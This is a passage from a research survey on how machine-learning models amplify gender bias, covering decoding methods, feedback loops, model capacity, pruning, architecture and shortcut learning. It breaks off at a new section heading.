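The forced choice produced most of these gendered answers, since the models had described the same pictures in neutral terms. The forced-answer argument also correctly predicts that the 26% minority among chefs disappears completely. But it predicts "female" for hairdressers and babysitters, and the models mostly answered "male". Makeup artists were the only occupation that all four models labeled mostly female.

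The argument could still hold if the models ignored the occupation and gave the majority gender among people in general, who may be mostly male in the training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt this, because the answers were so consistently male even for occupations that are not mostly male in text and images. However, they compared the answers with workforce statistics, not with the models' training data. The relevant figure would be women's share among hairdressers whose gender is hidden, which may differ from their share among all hairdressers.

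Measurements inside the models also count against a simple majority rule. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the models' internal representation of each picture with those of words such as "woman" and "father". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the representation leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed toward the final layer. When they gave a model only the name of a mostly female occupation, the female lean instead grew stronger in the late layers. One model also showed a milder collapse before its post-training. So the models had learned to associate these occupations with women, but that association did not determine their answers.

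### The most probable words and sampled words

Generating text requires a similar choice at every word. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the decoding method, the text-generation version of a decision rule, picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws words at random. At a temperature setting of 1, the draws follow the model's probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0, they approach greedy decoding. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used sampling because greedy decoding would reduce a model's range of answers to a single response.

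*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling in German-to-English translation, matching the two methods on BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations. Sampling correctly produced "she" 35% of the time and "her" 33% of the time, compared with 4% and 2% for beam search. Beam search did better than sampling on male pronouns and never replaced one with a female pronoun.

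This comparison probably overstates the effect of beam search. To equalize the scores, Roberts and colleagues trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data but trained the other model fully. A barely trained model may handle less common words badly with any decoding method.

Their tests on fully trained models are better evidence. Lowering the temperature or using beam search increased the share of male pronouns in translations from German and French into English. Male pronouns are more common in the English training text. In translations from English into German, the same changes increased the share of female pronouns. The German word "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you", so it is more common than "er" ("he"). In both languages, favoring the most probable output increased the share of the more common pronoun, whatever its gender.

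In some models, the choice between sampling and greedy decoding makes little overall difference. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional language model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. The main character was a woman in 78.6% of the sampled stories and 81.7% of those written with greedy decoding. If every story had had a 78.6% chance of a female main character, and greedy decoding had always picked the likelier gender, all the main characters would have been women. The small change suggests that the prompt had nearly settled the gender in most cases, or that decreases for some occupations offset most of the increases for others.

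Che and colleagues found much larger effects in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. While the whole text was still blank, they measured the probability that the main character would be a woman. Exact sampling produced women at almost the same rates. They then compared these probabilities with the share of women in the finished stories, using a slope that equals 1 when the two match and exceeds 1 when the stories exaggerate the majority. With greedy decoding, the slope was 2.17 for a model called LLaDA and 3.48 for another called Dream.

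LLaDA's default method draws words at random, yet its slope was 1.80. At each step it draws a word for every blank but keeps only the draws with the highest probabilities. If "he" is more probable than "she", a drawn "she" is more likely to be thrown away than a drawn "he". Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more probable gender by about 2.3, which would reduce a 40% chance of the other gender to 22%. The low temperature they used, 0.5, also contributed. A version that chose which blanks to fill without regard to the drawn words had a slope of 1.53.

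The order of filling had a separate effect. LLaDA first fills the blanks it can predict with the most confidence, and these words tend to favor a male character before any pronoun appears. Where the initial probabilities were close to even, the share of male characters rose from 55% when the model filled one blank per step to 80% when it filled four. For managers, the probability of a woman was 66% at the start, but only 21% of the finished stories had a female manager. A method that only favored the more probable gender would have made more than 66% of the managers women, so the order of filling is the more likely cause of this reversal.

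More random sampling can have other drawbacks. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that settings that produced more varied text also produced more text with negative sentiment.

### When outputs become training data

A model's answers can also become training data for later models, for example when people post photographs that software has tagged. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate the danger with pictures of female healthcare workers. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which are which. A model that always picks the most probable answer tags them all as nurses, so the next training set has a higher proportion of women labeled as nurses. If the model instead samples answers according to their probabilities, it tags about two-thirds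 as nurses, and the proportion stays the same.

They proved a limit on how far such a process can go. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and developers train a new model on everything collected so far. Suppose that a model's answers never differ from its own training data by more than δ on some measure, such as the share of women. Taori and Hashimoto call this consistent calibration, and it concerns the final answers, not the stated probabilities. However many rounds follow, the difference between the model's answers and the original human labels is then at most

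δ(m + k) / m

The limit exists because new human labels keep diluting the error, and without them there is no limit. Suppose the excess in the training data has settled at e. The model's answers then have an excess of at most e + δ and make up k/(m + k) of the new data, while the human labels have no excess. In the worst case, e stays constant if e = (e + δ) · k/(m + k), which gives e = δk/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the formula. The final error is at most 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples, and at most 5δ if it labels 80%.

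Sampling keeps δ small as long as the model's probabilities are accurate, but taking the most probable answer does not guarantee a small δ. For example, in their run on imSitu, Taori and Hashimoto chose the activities in which women were 60–80% of the people, about 70% on average. The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted women 90% of the time for these activities. With a δ of 20 points, the formula allows a share above 100%, so it sets no useful limit. After 16 rounds of feedback, the predicted rate was 97% when models labeled 80% of the new examples and 95% when they labeled half. Predictions for activities with a male majority shifted toward men in the same way. Most of the excess was therefore present before any feedback, and the feedback added five to seven points.

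Another of their experiments shows that taking the most probable answer does not always lead to amplification. They trained a classifier on small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when models labeled half of the new examples, and by 0.8 when they labeled 80%. The classifier was accurate, so there were few unclear cases. Taori and Hashimoto also point to a conjecture that a model that fits its training labels perfectly, including the unpredictable ones, may give different answers to similar inputs in roughly the same proportions as the training data. Its answers would then resemble samples, even though each one is the most probable.

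They tested this idea by counting quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, in the output of a language model that used beam search. After 13 rounds the average was 5.7 per output, compared with 0.6 for a model that sampled. Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model reduced its average to 0.8. Jia and colleagues had suspected that overfitting causes amplification, but here it prevented a distortion from growing. Both can be true, because an overfitted model can be too confident about each case while its answers still vary from case to case. However, this experiment did not measure gender, and neither study tested whether overfitting causes gender amplification.

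Newer studies disagree about whether gender bias grows when a language model is repeatedly trained on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on human-written biographies. Then, for five rounds, they had it write new biographies and trained it again on those. In the main version, the model wrote by continuing the opening words of real biographies. They then tested how well it recognized the professions of men and women in real biographies it had not seen. A score summarizing the differences in recognition rates between men and women rose from 13.18 to 19.38. This score measures unequal errors, which can cause amplification but are not themselves amplification.

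The bias score did not rise steadily in every version. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples instead, the score rose to 18.82 in the second round and fell to 13.45 by the fifth. When each round restarted from the original model, so that only the text carried over, the score for continued biographies moved up and down and ended at 17.92. The model became steadily better at predicting its training text, so Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. But the model had written more and more of that text itself, and in the main version its score on a general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32.

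Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found that bias moved toward a stable level instead. They did not retrain their model, Gemma-2-2b, but fed its outputs back as prompts three times. They started with sets of prompts at three levels of bias and measured the share of resulting texts whose meaning leaned strongly toward one gender. This share rose from 0.080 to 0.109 for the least biased set, and fell from 0.180 to 0.134 and from 0.273 to 0.203 for the other two. They conclude that the model has its own level of bias, around 0.11 to 0.13, and returns to it from either side.

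Three rounds are too few to establish this, and the most biased set was still well above the proposed level at the end. A second measure, based on stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 and from 0.467 to 0.579 for the two less biased sets and hardly changed for the third, at about 0.54. Any stable level on that measure must be much higher than the proposed one.

A result from the study of how languages evolve could explain such a return. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes chains of ideal learners. Each learns from the previous learner's output, samples an explanation in proportion to its probability, and produces data for the next. The chain converges to the prior, which is the learners' assumptions before they saw any data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this result to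 language models trained on their own output, treating the models' built-in tendencies as the prior. If so, bias grows when the starting data is less biased than the model's own tendencies and shrinks when it is more biased. But real neural networks are far from ideal learners, and a steady supply of human data would pull the chain back toward that data.

Generated images have not consistently increased bias either. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the images in two training collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion, then trained new models on them. Some measures of bias rose and others fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures may have repeated biases already in the collections, and that blurred faces may have kept the new models from learning about gender at all.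 They never retrained the image generator on its own pictures, so their experiment covers only one round of feedback.

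## Does amplification change when only the model or its training changes?

Researchers can test whether a model's design or training contributes to amplification by holding the training data fixed and changing one feature, such as the model's size or how long it trains. Any consistent change in amplification must then come from that feature. Careful researchers train each version many times to rule out chance differences. This test can show that the model or its training affects amplification, but it can't show that the data has no effect.

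Hall and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They used artificial groups instead of gender, which let them choose exactly how strong the inequality was.

### An artificial inequality

Hall and colleagues used three standard collections of small images. Fashion MNIST shows clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show animals, vehicles and other objects. They randomly assigned half of each collection's categories to a "positive" class and the rest to a "negative" class, and trained networks to tell the two classes apart. They created two groups by inverting some of the images, like photographic negatives. Inversion stands in for gender and the class for a label such as "cooking".

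Hall and colleagues set the strength of the inequality with a number ε between 0 and 1/2. They inverted positive images with probability 1/2 − ε and negative images with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0 inversion is unrelated to the class, and at ε = 1/2 it determines the class. At ε = 0.3, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. If the classes are the same size, 80% of the uninverted images are positive.

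They measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure, from group to class, on test images with the same inequality. A network that looked only at whether an image was inverted would have an amplification of 1/2 − ε. At ε = 0.3, for example, it would classify 80% of the images correctly, but it would label all of the ordinary images positive instead of 80% of them, so its amplification would be 0.20.

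### The strength of the inequality, the size of the model and the amount of data

Hall and colleagues first varied ε, using an 18-layer network on Fashion MNIST. The networks amplified every inequality between ε = 0 and ε = 1/2, but there was no amplification at either endpoint. Amplification generally grew with ε until the inequality was nearly complete, when there was little left to exaggerate. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 gave similar results, except that amplification peaked at a lower ε and was negative at ε = 1/2. Hall and colleagues suspect that this network sometimes failed to detect the inversion. In a preliminary test, a network trained only to detect inversion was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 100% of the time on Fashion MNIST.

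They then kept the data fixed and varied the model's capacity, meaning how complex a pattern it can learn. They did this on CIFAR-100 by changing the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers (from 4 to 64 channels) or the weight decay, a penalty on large internal numbers that limits what a network can learn. In all three cases, amplification followed a V shape, falling as capacity increased from a low level and then rising again. A larger model may therefore amplify more or less than a smaller one, depending on where the two lie on the curve.

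Hall and colleagues explain each side of the V differently. A network with little capacity has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which here is inversion. A network with a lot of capacity can detect both the object and the inversion, and use the inversion to become more confident about its training images. The researchers did not test the first explanation separately, and their test of the second, described below, gave a mixed result.

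Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, even where amplification was rising too. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, but amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, so a developer who chose the weight decay for accuracy alone would get more amplification than necessary.

To test the effect of training set size, Hall and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training images. They kept the inequality the same and adjusted the number of passes through the data so that every network received the same number of updates. More data always improved accuracy, but amplification was highest for training sets of intermediate size. They suggest that networks trained on very few examples learned accidental patterns and missed the inequality altogether, and so could not amplify it.

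### Overconfidence

Jia and colleagues suspected that overfitting leads to amplification by making a model overconfident. Hall and colleagues' results give this idea little support. As they increased model capacity, amplification first fell while overconfidence rose, then both rose. As they reduced the training set, overconfidence kept rising, but amplification rose and then fell. Hall and colleagues describe the relationship between overconfidence and amplification as weak, and the abstract of another version of their study, *Bias Amplification in Image Classification*, does not list overconfidence among the factors related to amplification.

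However, Jia and colleagues found amplification in a model's probabilities, while Hall and colleagues measured it in final answers. A network gives the same answer whether it assigns that answer an accurate 70% probability or an overconfident 95%. Overconfidence can therefore increase amplification in the probabilities without changing the final answers.

### Stages of training

Amplification also changed greatly during training. Hall and colleagues followed 50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3. Amplification was strongest early in training, declined as the networks became more accurate, and rose slightly near the end. It rose a little each time the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to a network's weights.

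Early in training, the networks were accurate on images whose inversion status was typical of their class, such as inverted images from the negative class, but very inaccurate on the others. This suggests that they first learned to judge the class by inversion, which is right 80% of the time at ε = 0.3, and only later learned to recognize the objects.

To check this, Hall and colleagues swapped the two roles. The networks now had to detect inversion, and the object in the image determined the group. The networks reduced the inequality early in training because they learned the easy task first and did not need to use the group. Most of the reduction disappeared later.

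### What is easier to recognize

In a final experiment, Hall and colleagues controlled how visible the class and the group were by blending two CIFAR-10 pictures into one. The first picture determined the class, such as airplane, and the second determined the group, such as bird. When the class picture was more visible, the networks reduced the inequality. Amplification began to rise once the group picture was more visible, and it became positive as the group picture grew clearer still. Hall and colleagues conclude that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognize than the class.

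A network can reduce an inequality through ordinary errors. Suppose 80% of a group is positive, and a network ignores the group and classifies 90% of the images correctly. It will label 74% of the group positive (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), which is six points too few. To amplify the inequality, a network must rely on the group enough to outweigh this effect.

### From inverted images to gender

Unlike gender, inversion affects the whole image and has no natural connection with the objects in it, and Hall and colleagues knew the group of every image for certain. Gender is clear in some photographs and hidden in others, it is related to clothing and surroundings, and its labels are often guesses. The classes were also unusual because each was a random mixture of categories. Hall and colleagues caution that they studied only image classification with two classes and two groups.

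The finding about what is easier to recognize seems to apply to gender. It fits Wang and Russakovsky's experiment, where covering people to hide their gender increased amplification from object to gender. In both studies, predictions for the label that was harder to see shifted toward the value associated with the easier one.

This finding is hard for developers to use because they cannot control how easy gender is to recognize in a photograph. They can choose a model's size, weight decay and training time to reduce amplification, but they need gender labels to measure the effect. There is also less evidence that the V-shaped relationship between capacity and amplification holds for gender.

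### Compressed models

Developers often compress networks to run on small devices such as phones. Pruning sets many of a network's internal numbers to zero, and quantization stores the numbers less precisely. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested both methods on networks trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes, including gender. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs, but blond men only 0.85%.

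Pruning 95% of the network reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false-positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the network labeled blond) rose by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for women. Among men, the rate doubled for those not labeled "young" and rose by only 5.4% for those who were. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves overall accuracy at the expense of accuracy on rare combinations of attributes, and so amplifies existing bias.

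However, these uneven errors did not widen the gender gap in who received the label. The error rate for men had a large relative increase, but only from a very low 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the share of blond women whom the network missed rose from 19% to 27%. The published error rates are enough to estimate how many people of each gender received the label.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
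| Blond according to the dataset | 20.2% | 2.3% | 17.9 points |
| Labeled blond by the full network | 19.7% | 1.8% | 17.9 points |
| Labeled blond after 95% pruning | 18.3% | 2.1% | 16.2 points |

The full network reproduced the gap. Pruning narrowed it, because the pruned network labeled fewer women and more men as blond. Hooker and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that compression can distribute errors unfairly, but not that it exaggerates the inequality in the data.

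In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh measured amplification directly. They trained networks to predict all 40 CelebA attributes, pruned 80% to 99.5% of each network, and ran each experiment from five random starting points. Their measure resembles the 2017 measure, but it uses each person's recorded gender and compares the predictions with the test labels instead of the training labels. Amplification rose only slightly up to about 95% pruning and more steeply after that. With a different pruning method and longer training, they also avoided the loss of accuracy that Hooker and colleagues had found. The effect of compression therefore depends on how developers do it.

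Changing what the network had to predict affected amplification more than moderate pruning did. When Iofinova and colleagues trained a network to predict only "oval face", amplification with respect to gender was 0.15, compared with 0.04 when they trained it on all 40 attributes together. For "big nose" the figures were 0.11 and 0.03. Adding only the gender label did not reduce amplification. The researchers suggest that learning many attributes makes a network rely on more varied features. The photographs were the same in both cases, but training on all 40 attributes adds 39 labels to each photograph, so the data were not completely fixed.

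The decision rule explains the extra amplification in heavily pruned networks better than overconfidence does. Pruning 99.5% of a network that predicted all 40 attributes reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 0.054 to 0.013, so overconfidence cannot explain why such networks amplified more. Pruning also roughly doubled the share of predictions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, which gave the decision rule more uncertain cases to settle. When Iofinova and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each attribute so that the network predicted it about as often as it occurred, amplification almost disappeared in networks with up to 90% pruning.

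Part of the amplification may also come from poor labels. Iofinova and colleagues found that even people have trouble judging "pointy nose". They also note that annotators labeled neckties from full photographs, while the networks usually received cropped versions in which the tie was often missing. In such cases, a network has to predict the label from other features of the person.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

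Image models also differ in architecture. Convolutional networks build up an image description from small neighboring areas, while vision transformers compare patches across the whole image. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, trained four networks of each type on photographs of chief executives, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. In the other, 90% of the executives and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. The test set was balanced.

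Training on the unequal set reduced accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points for the transformers and 11 points for the convolutional networks. Mandal and colleagues conclude that transformers amplify gender bias more, perhaps because they take in more of the image and so find more clues to gender. But the loss of accuracy is only indirect evidence of amplification, because it does not show which way the errors went.

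The comparison was also not entirely fair, because Mandal and colleagues retrained each whole transformer but only the last parts of each convolutional network. The transformers could therefore learn more from the unequal photographs. Judging from their figures, the transformers were also right only about 45% of the time after training on balanced data, compared with about 65% for the convolutional networks. The difference in amplification could come from how well the networks had learned the task rather than from their architecture.

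A second test avoided some of these problems by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its developer, OpenAI, offers versions with transformers and versions with convolutional networks. Mandal and colleagues had four versions choose from 100 occupations for photographs of men and women. For the women, the three most common choices made up 59% of the transformers' answers and 52.5% of the convolutional networks' answers. For the men, the figures were 48% and 46.5%. A high figure means that the model gave the same few answers repeatedly, which need not be stereotypes. For example, one transformer's three most common choices for men included "hairdresser".

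Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They measured how strongly 131 versions of CLIP, with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets, associated groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while architecture, model size and the amount of data had no significant effect.

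This is good evidence that data matters more than architecture for associations of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about gender amplification. Ghate and colleagues did not compare the associations with those in the training data, and they combined gender with race, age, and flowers and insects in their analysis. Only 17 of the 131 versions used convolutional image networks. They also looked for a steady rise or fall in bias with model size, so they could have missed a V-shaped relationship like the one Hall and colleagues found.

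### Deeper image generators

Image generators show the clearest effect of architecture on real gender labels. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, on the same CelebA photographs. They varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that reduce an image to a more abstract description, and generated 10,000 pictures for the comparison. Women made up 58.3% of the people in the training photographs.

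| Encoding blocks | Women in the generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% |
| 2, with more parameters | 59.2% |
| 3 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% |

The larger two-block model had almost as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the six-block model, but it stayed close to the training rate. Depth therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Hakemi and colleagues also found that, with pictures of handwritten sixes and nines, the shallowest model roughly matched the proportions in the data and deeper ones exaggerated them.

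Hakemi and colleagues argue that a deeper model merges similar training images into a single, more general pattern, which usually resembles the majority. The models drew pictures from random noise without a text prompt, so unlike a classifier forced to give one answer, they didn't have to choose the most probable gender each time. However, the paper reports only one figure for each depth, so some of the sharp rise between four and five blocks could be chance variation between training runs.

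### Random variation and size in language models

To measure this kind of chance variation in language models, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 models were trained on the same English text, but the runs at each size had different starting weights and received the text in different orders.

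Gender bias appeared at about the same stage in these runs. Between steps 100 and 1,000 of the 143,000 in training, the models began to learn grammatical agreement for gender and, at the same time, suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. Bias on a test of more varied stereotypes rose around the same point, though less sharply.

The bias scores varied widely between runs, which Van der Wal and colleagues attribute mostly to small and unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. None of the tests compared a model's answers with the rates in its training text, so the experiment shows when a gender preference develops but not whether it is stronger than the one in the data.

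Chance can also affect which parts of a network produce the bias. In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) studied the language model BERT and a compressed version of it, DistilBERT. They could not trace the bias to any particular layer. For rare classes with a large gender imbalance, the bias came more from some attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, than from others. But when they repeated the final stage of training, different heads were involved. Removing the heads responsible in one trained model might therefore not reduce the bias in another.

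Some evidence suggests that larger language models can pick up more gender bias from further training. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, after adding biased, model-written examples to their training data. The models raised their salary recommendations more for men than for women. This difference in raises generally grew with model size, though more slowly among the larger models. The result does not establish amplification, because it measures the change from each model's earlier recommendations rather than any excess over the gap in the added examples.

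Better experiments are possible because several families of language models now have public training data and saved copies from throughout training. In *Position*, a call for more research on how models develop during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that research on gender bias has yet to build on these models. They also ask how many women the training data should contain for an image generator to show women in a profession at a chosen rate, which nobody can yet answer. They note that using the same rate in the data is not enough and that no current training method reliably produces the desired result.

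## Do models use gender as a shortcut?

Hall and colleagues' networks amplified an inequality mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class. Shortcut learning would explain this. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data and is easy to learn, but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used this idea to connect many failures that had seemed unrelated. For example, a network that recognized cows in pastures failed on cows at the beach, because it had learned to detect grass. In their own demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons by position, because every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left. When they moved the shapes, the network did no better than guessing.

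According to the shortcut explanation, models end up relying on signs of gender, such as pronouns or clothing, more than their predictive value warrants. Gender correlates with the label in the training data, and these signs are easy to detect, so using them is at first the fastest way for training to reduce the model's error. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that inferred gender from the names of women's colleges after its developers had removed applicants' names. They suggest that a model's decisions may come to depend entirely on such a cue, and they connect this with bias amplification, but they did no experiments on gender.

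This definition of a shortcut concerns models that fail when conditions change, whereas researchers measure amplification on new data of the same kind as the training data. A model can therefore use a shortcut without amplifying anything. Position predicted shape perfectly in the star and moon pictures, so a network that used position would make no errors on similar pictures. Gender predicts most labels imperfectly, so a model that uses it as a shortcut will make errors that follow the stereotype, and these can amplify an inequality.

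### How a shortcut widens a gap

Suppose that 70% of the women and 30% of the men in a dataset have some label. In a share *s* of cases, a model answers from gender alone, giving the label to every woman and no man. In all other cases it answers correctly. The predicted rates are then

- for women, 0.7(1 − s) + s
- for men, 0.3(1 − s)

and the gap between them is 0.4 + 0.6s. With s = 0.2, the model gives the label to 76% of women and 24% of men, so the gap grows from 40 to 52 points. The model is still right 94% of the time, because gender alone gives the correct answer in 70% of the cases where the model uses nothing else.

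Some reliance on gender may be justified. If 5% of the inputs contain no other evidence, even the most accurate model has to answer from gender in those cases, and because it must give a single answer, the gap widens to 43 points. A shortcut would explain the other nine points, which come from cases where the model does not use better evidence in the input.

A model can also use objects as a shortcut for predicting gender. Wang and Russakovsky's results for COCO fit this explanation better, and provide little evidence that their models used gender as a shortcut for recognizing objects.

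### Easy cues and accurate cues

If the training data determined *s*, a model would use each cue according to how well that cue predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial data with a main cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most that often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its numbers, so that it took up more of the input.

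Because the two cues were correlated, even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured only the excess:

shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the best classifier's reliance on it

Reliance on the shortcut here means how closely a model's answers follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the main cue. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the main cue, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less accurate. In one test, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its numbers were 64 times as large as the main cue's, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

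Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for simple networks with one very wide hidden layer. Let *a* be the size of a cue's numbers and μ a quantity that rises with its predictivity. Such a network leans toward the more available cue when

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) > 0

If the cues are equally predictive, the network leans toward the more available one. It also leans toward a cue with three times the availability and half the μ of the other, since 3 × ½ is more than 1. The derivation depends on several approximations, and there is no such lean in purely linear networks under the same analysis.

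They found similar effects in photographs. Networks that classified birds relied too much on the background, and did better when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed the background's color. Networks trained to predict the label "attractive" for CelebA faces relied too much on whether the person was smiling. None of these tests used gender as the shortcut. They show that how much a model relies on a cue depends on more than how useful the cue is, but they don't show whether signs of gender are unusually available.

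### When another cue predicts the label perfectly

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that ordinary training can make a model rely more on a shortcut than on a part of the input that always gives the right answer. Each of their artificial examples had a label of +1 or −1 and an input of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the label. Another was the shortcut, which matched the label's sign 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise.

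They trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 examples, and it classified all of them correctly. They then tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the perfect cue would have made no errors, but this one was right less than 40% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples in which the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the others.

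The reason lies in the quantity that training minimizes. For a label y and a model output f(x), the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

The product y·f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin even after the answer is correct. Earlier work proved that when a linear model can separate the data perfectly, training approaches the solution with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This favors the shortcut, because its numbers are large and need only small weights to produce that margin. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for 10% of the training examples, but the model can correct these by putting small weights on the noise, in effect memorizing them. The correction fails on new examples because their noise is different. Puli and colleagues prove that the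 solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue when exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut's numbers are large enough and there is enough noise.

This also explains why Puli and colleagues found a shortcut in a linear model while Hermann and colleagues found almost none. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained no extra noise that a linear model could use to memorize the exceptions.

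Puli and colleagues' accuracies also show that a model can rely heavily on a shortcut without amplifying the gap in its data. If we call the shortcut's two values "woman" and "man", 90% of women and 10% of men have the label +1. On new data with the same proportions, a model with these accuracies would give the label to about 88% of women (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) and 12% of men, so the gap would shrink from 80 points to 76. The noise causes random errors that pull the two rates together, and here they slightly outweigh the errors from the shortcut, which push the rates apart.

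### Hair color in CelebA

The best-known test of a gender shortcut in photographs is recognizing blond hair in CelebA, the task Hooker and colleagues gave their compressed networks. Few of the blond people in the dataset are men, so a network can reach a low average error by associating blond hair with women, but it will then miss many blond men.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) trained networks of increasing width on this task, weighting the photographs so that blond women, blond men, other women and other men counted equally despite their unequal numbers. The highest error for any group was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for wide networks that made no errors on the training photographs. In these wide networks, blond men had the highest error. The average error over all photographs fell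 as the networks got wider.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A small network cannot memorize the blond men, and the weighting penalizes errors on them heavily, so it has to learn features that work for both genders. A large network can use gender for most photographs and memorize the exceptions. On artificial data, larger models stopped doing worse on the minority when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equal in size.

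Model size mattered only with the weighting; the worst group did badly at every size without it. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that, with ordinary training, larger models generally did no worse on the worst group, and sometimes did better if they had first been trained on other data. So there is no general rule that larger models rely more on shortcuts.

Puli and colleagues kept the CelebA photographs the same and changed the loss. Their alternative losses discourage very large margins, for example by adding a penalty of λ·log(1 + f(x)²), where λ sets the penalty's strength. These losses are meant to give every example a similar margin. A model that relies on a shortcut cannot easily do this, because the shortcut raises the margin on some examples and lowers it on others.

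| Training loss | Accuracy for the worst group, settings chosen with gender labels | The same, settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Four alternatives | 79.4–82.8% | 70.3–76.7% |

These are averages of only two runs, and the 72.8% has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the first comparison is uncertain, but the second is clearer. With the ordinary loss, changing only the learning rate and weight decay also changed the worst group's accuracy by more than 20 points. The photographs and labels were the same in every run, so they alone cannot have determined how much the networks relied on gender.

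Neither paper reports how many men and women the networks labeled blond. The error rate on blond men, the worst group, is a poor guide to amplification because blond men are rare. If a network missed 60% of them and made no other errors, women's share of the people labeled blond would rise from 94% to 98%. But the gap between the percentages of women and men labeled blond would widen by only about 1.4 points, because only 2.3% of men are blond. Errors on women can easily cancel out that increase, as they did in Hooker and colleagues' uncompressed network.

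This shortcut also depends on training with CelebA. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) left CelebA out of their tests because versions of CLIP not trained on it showed no significant gender bias on that dataset.

### Occupations in online biographies

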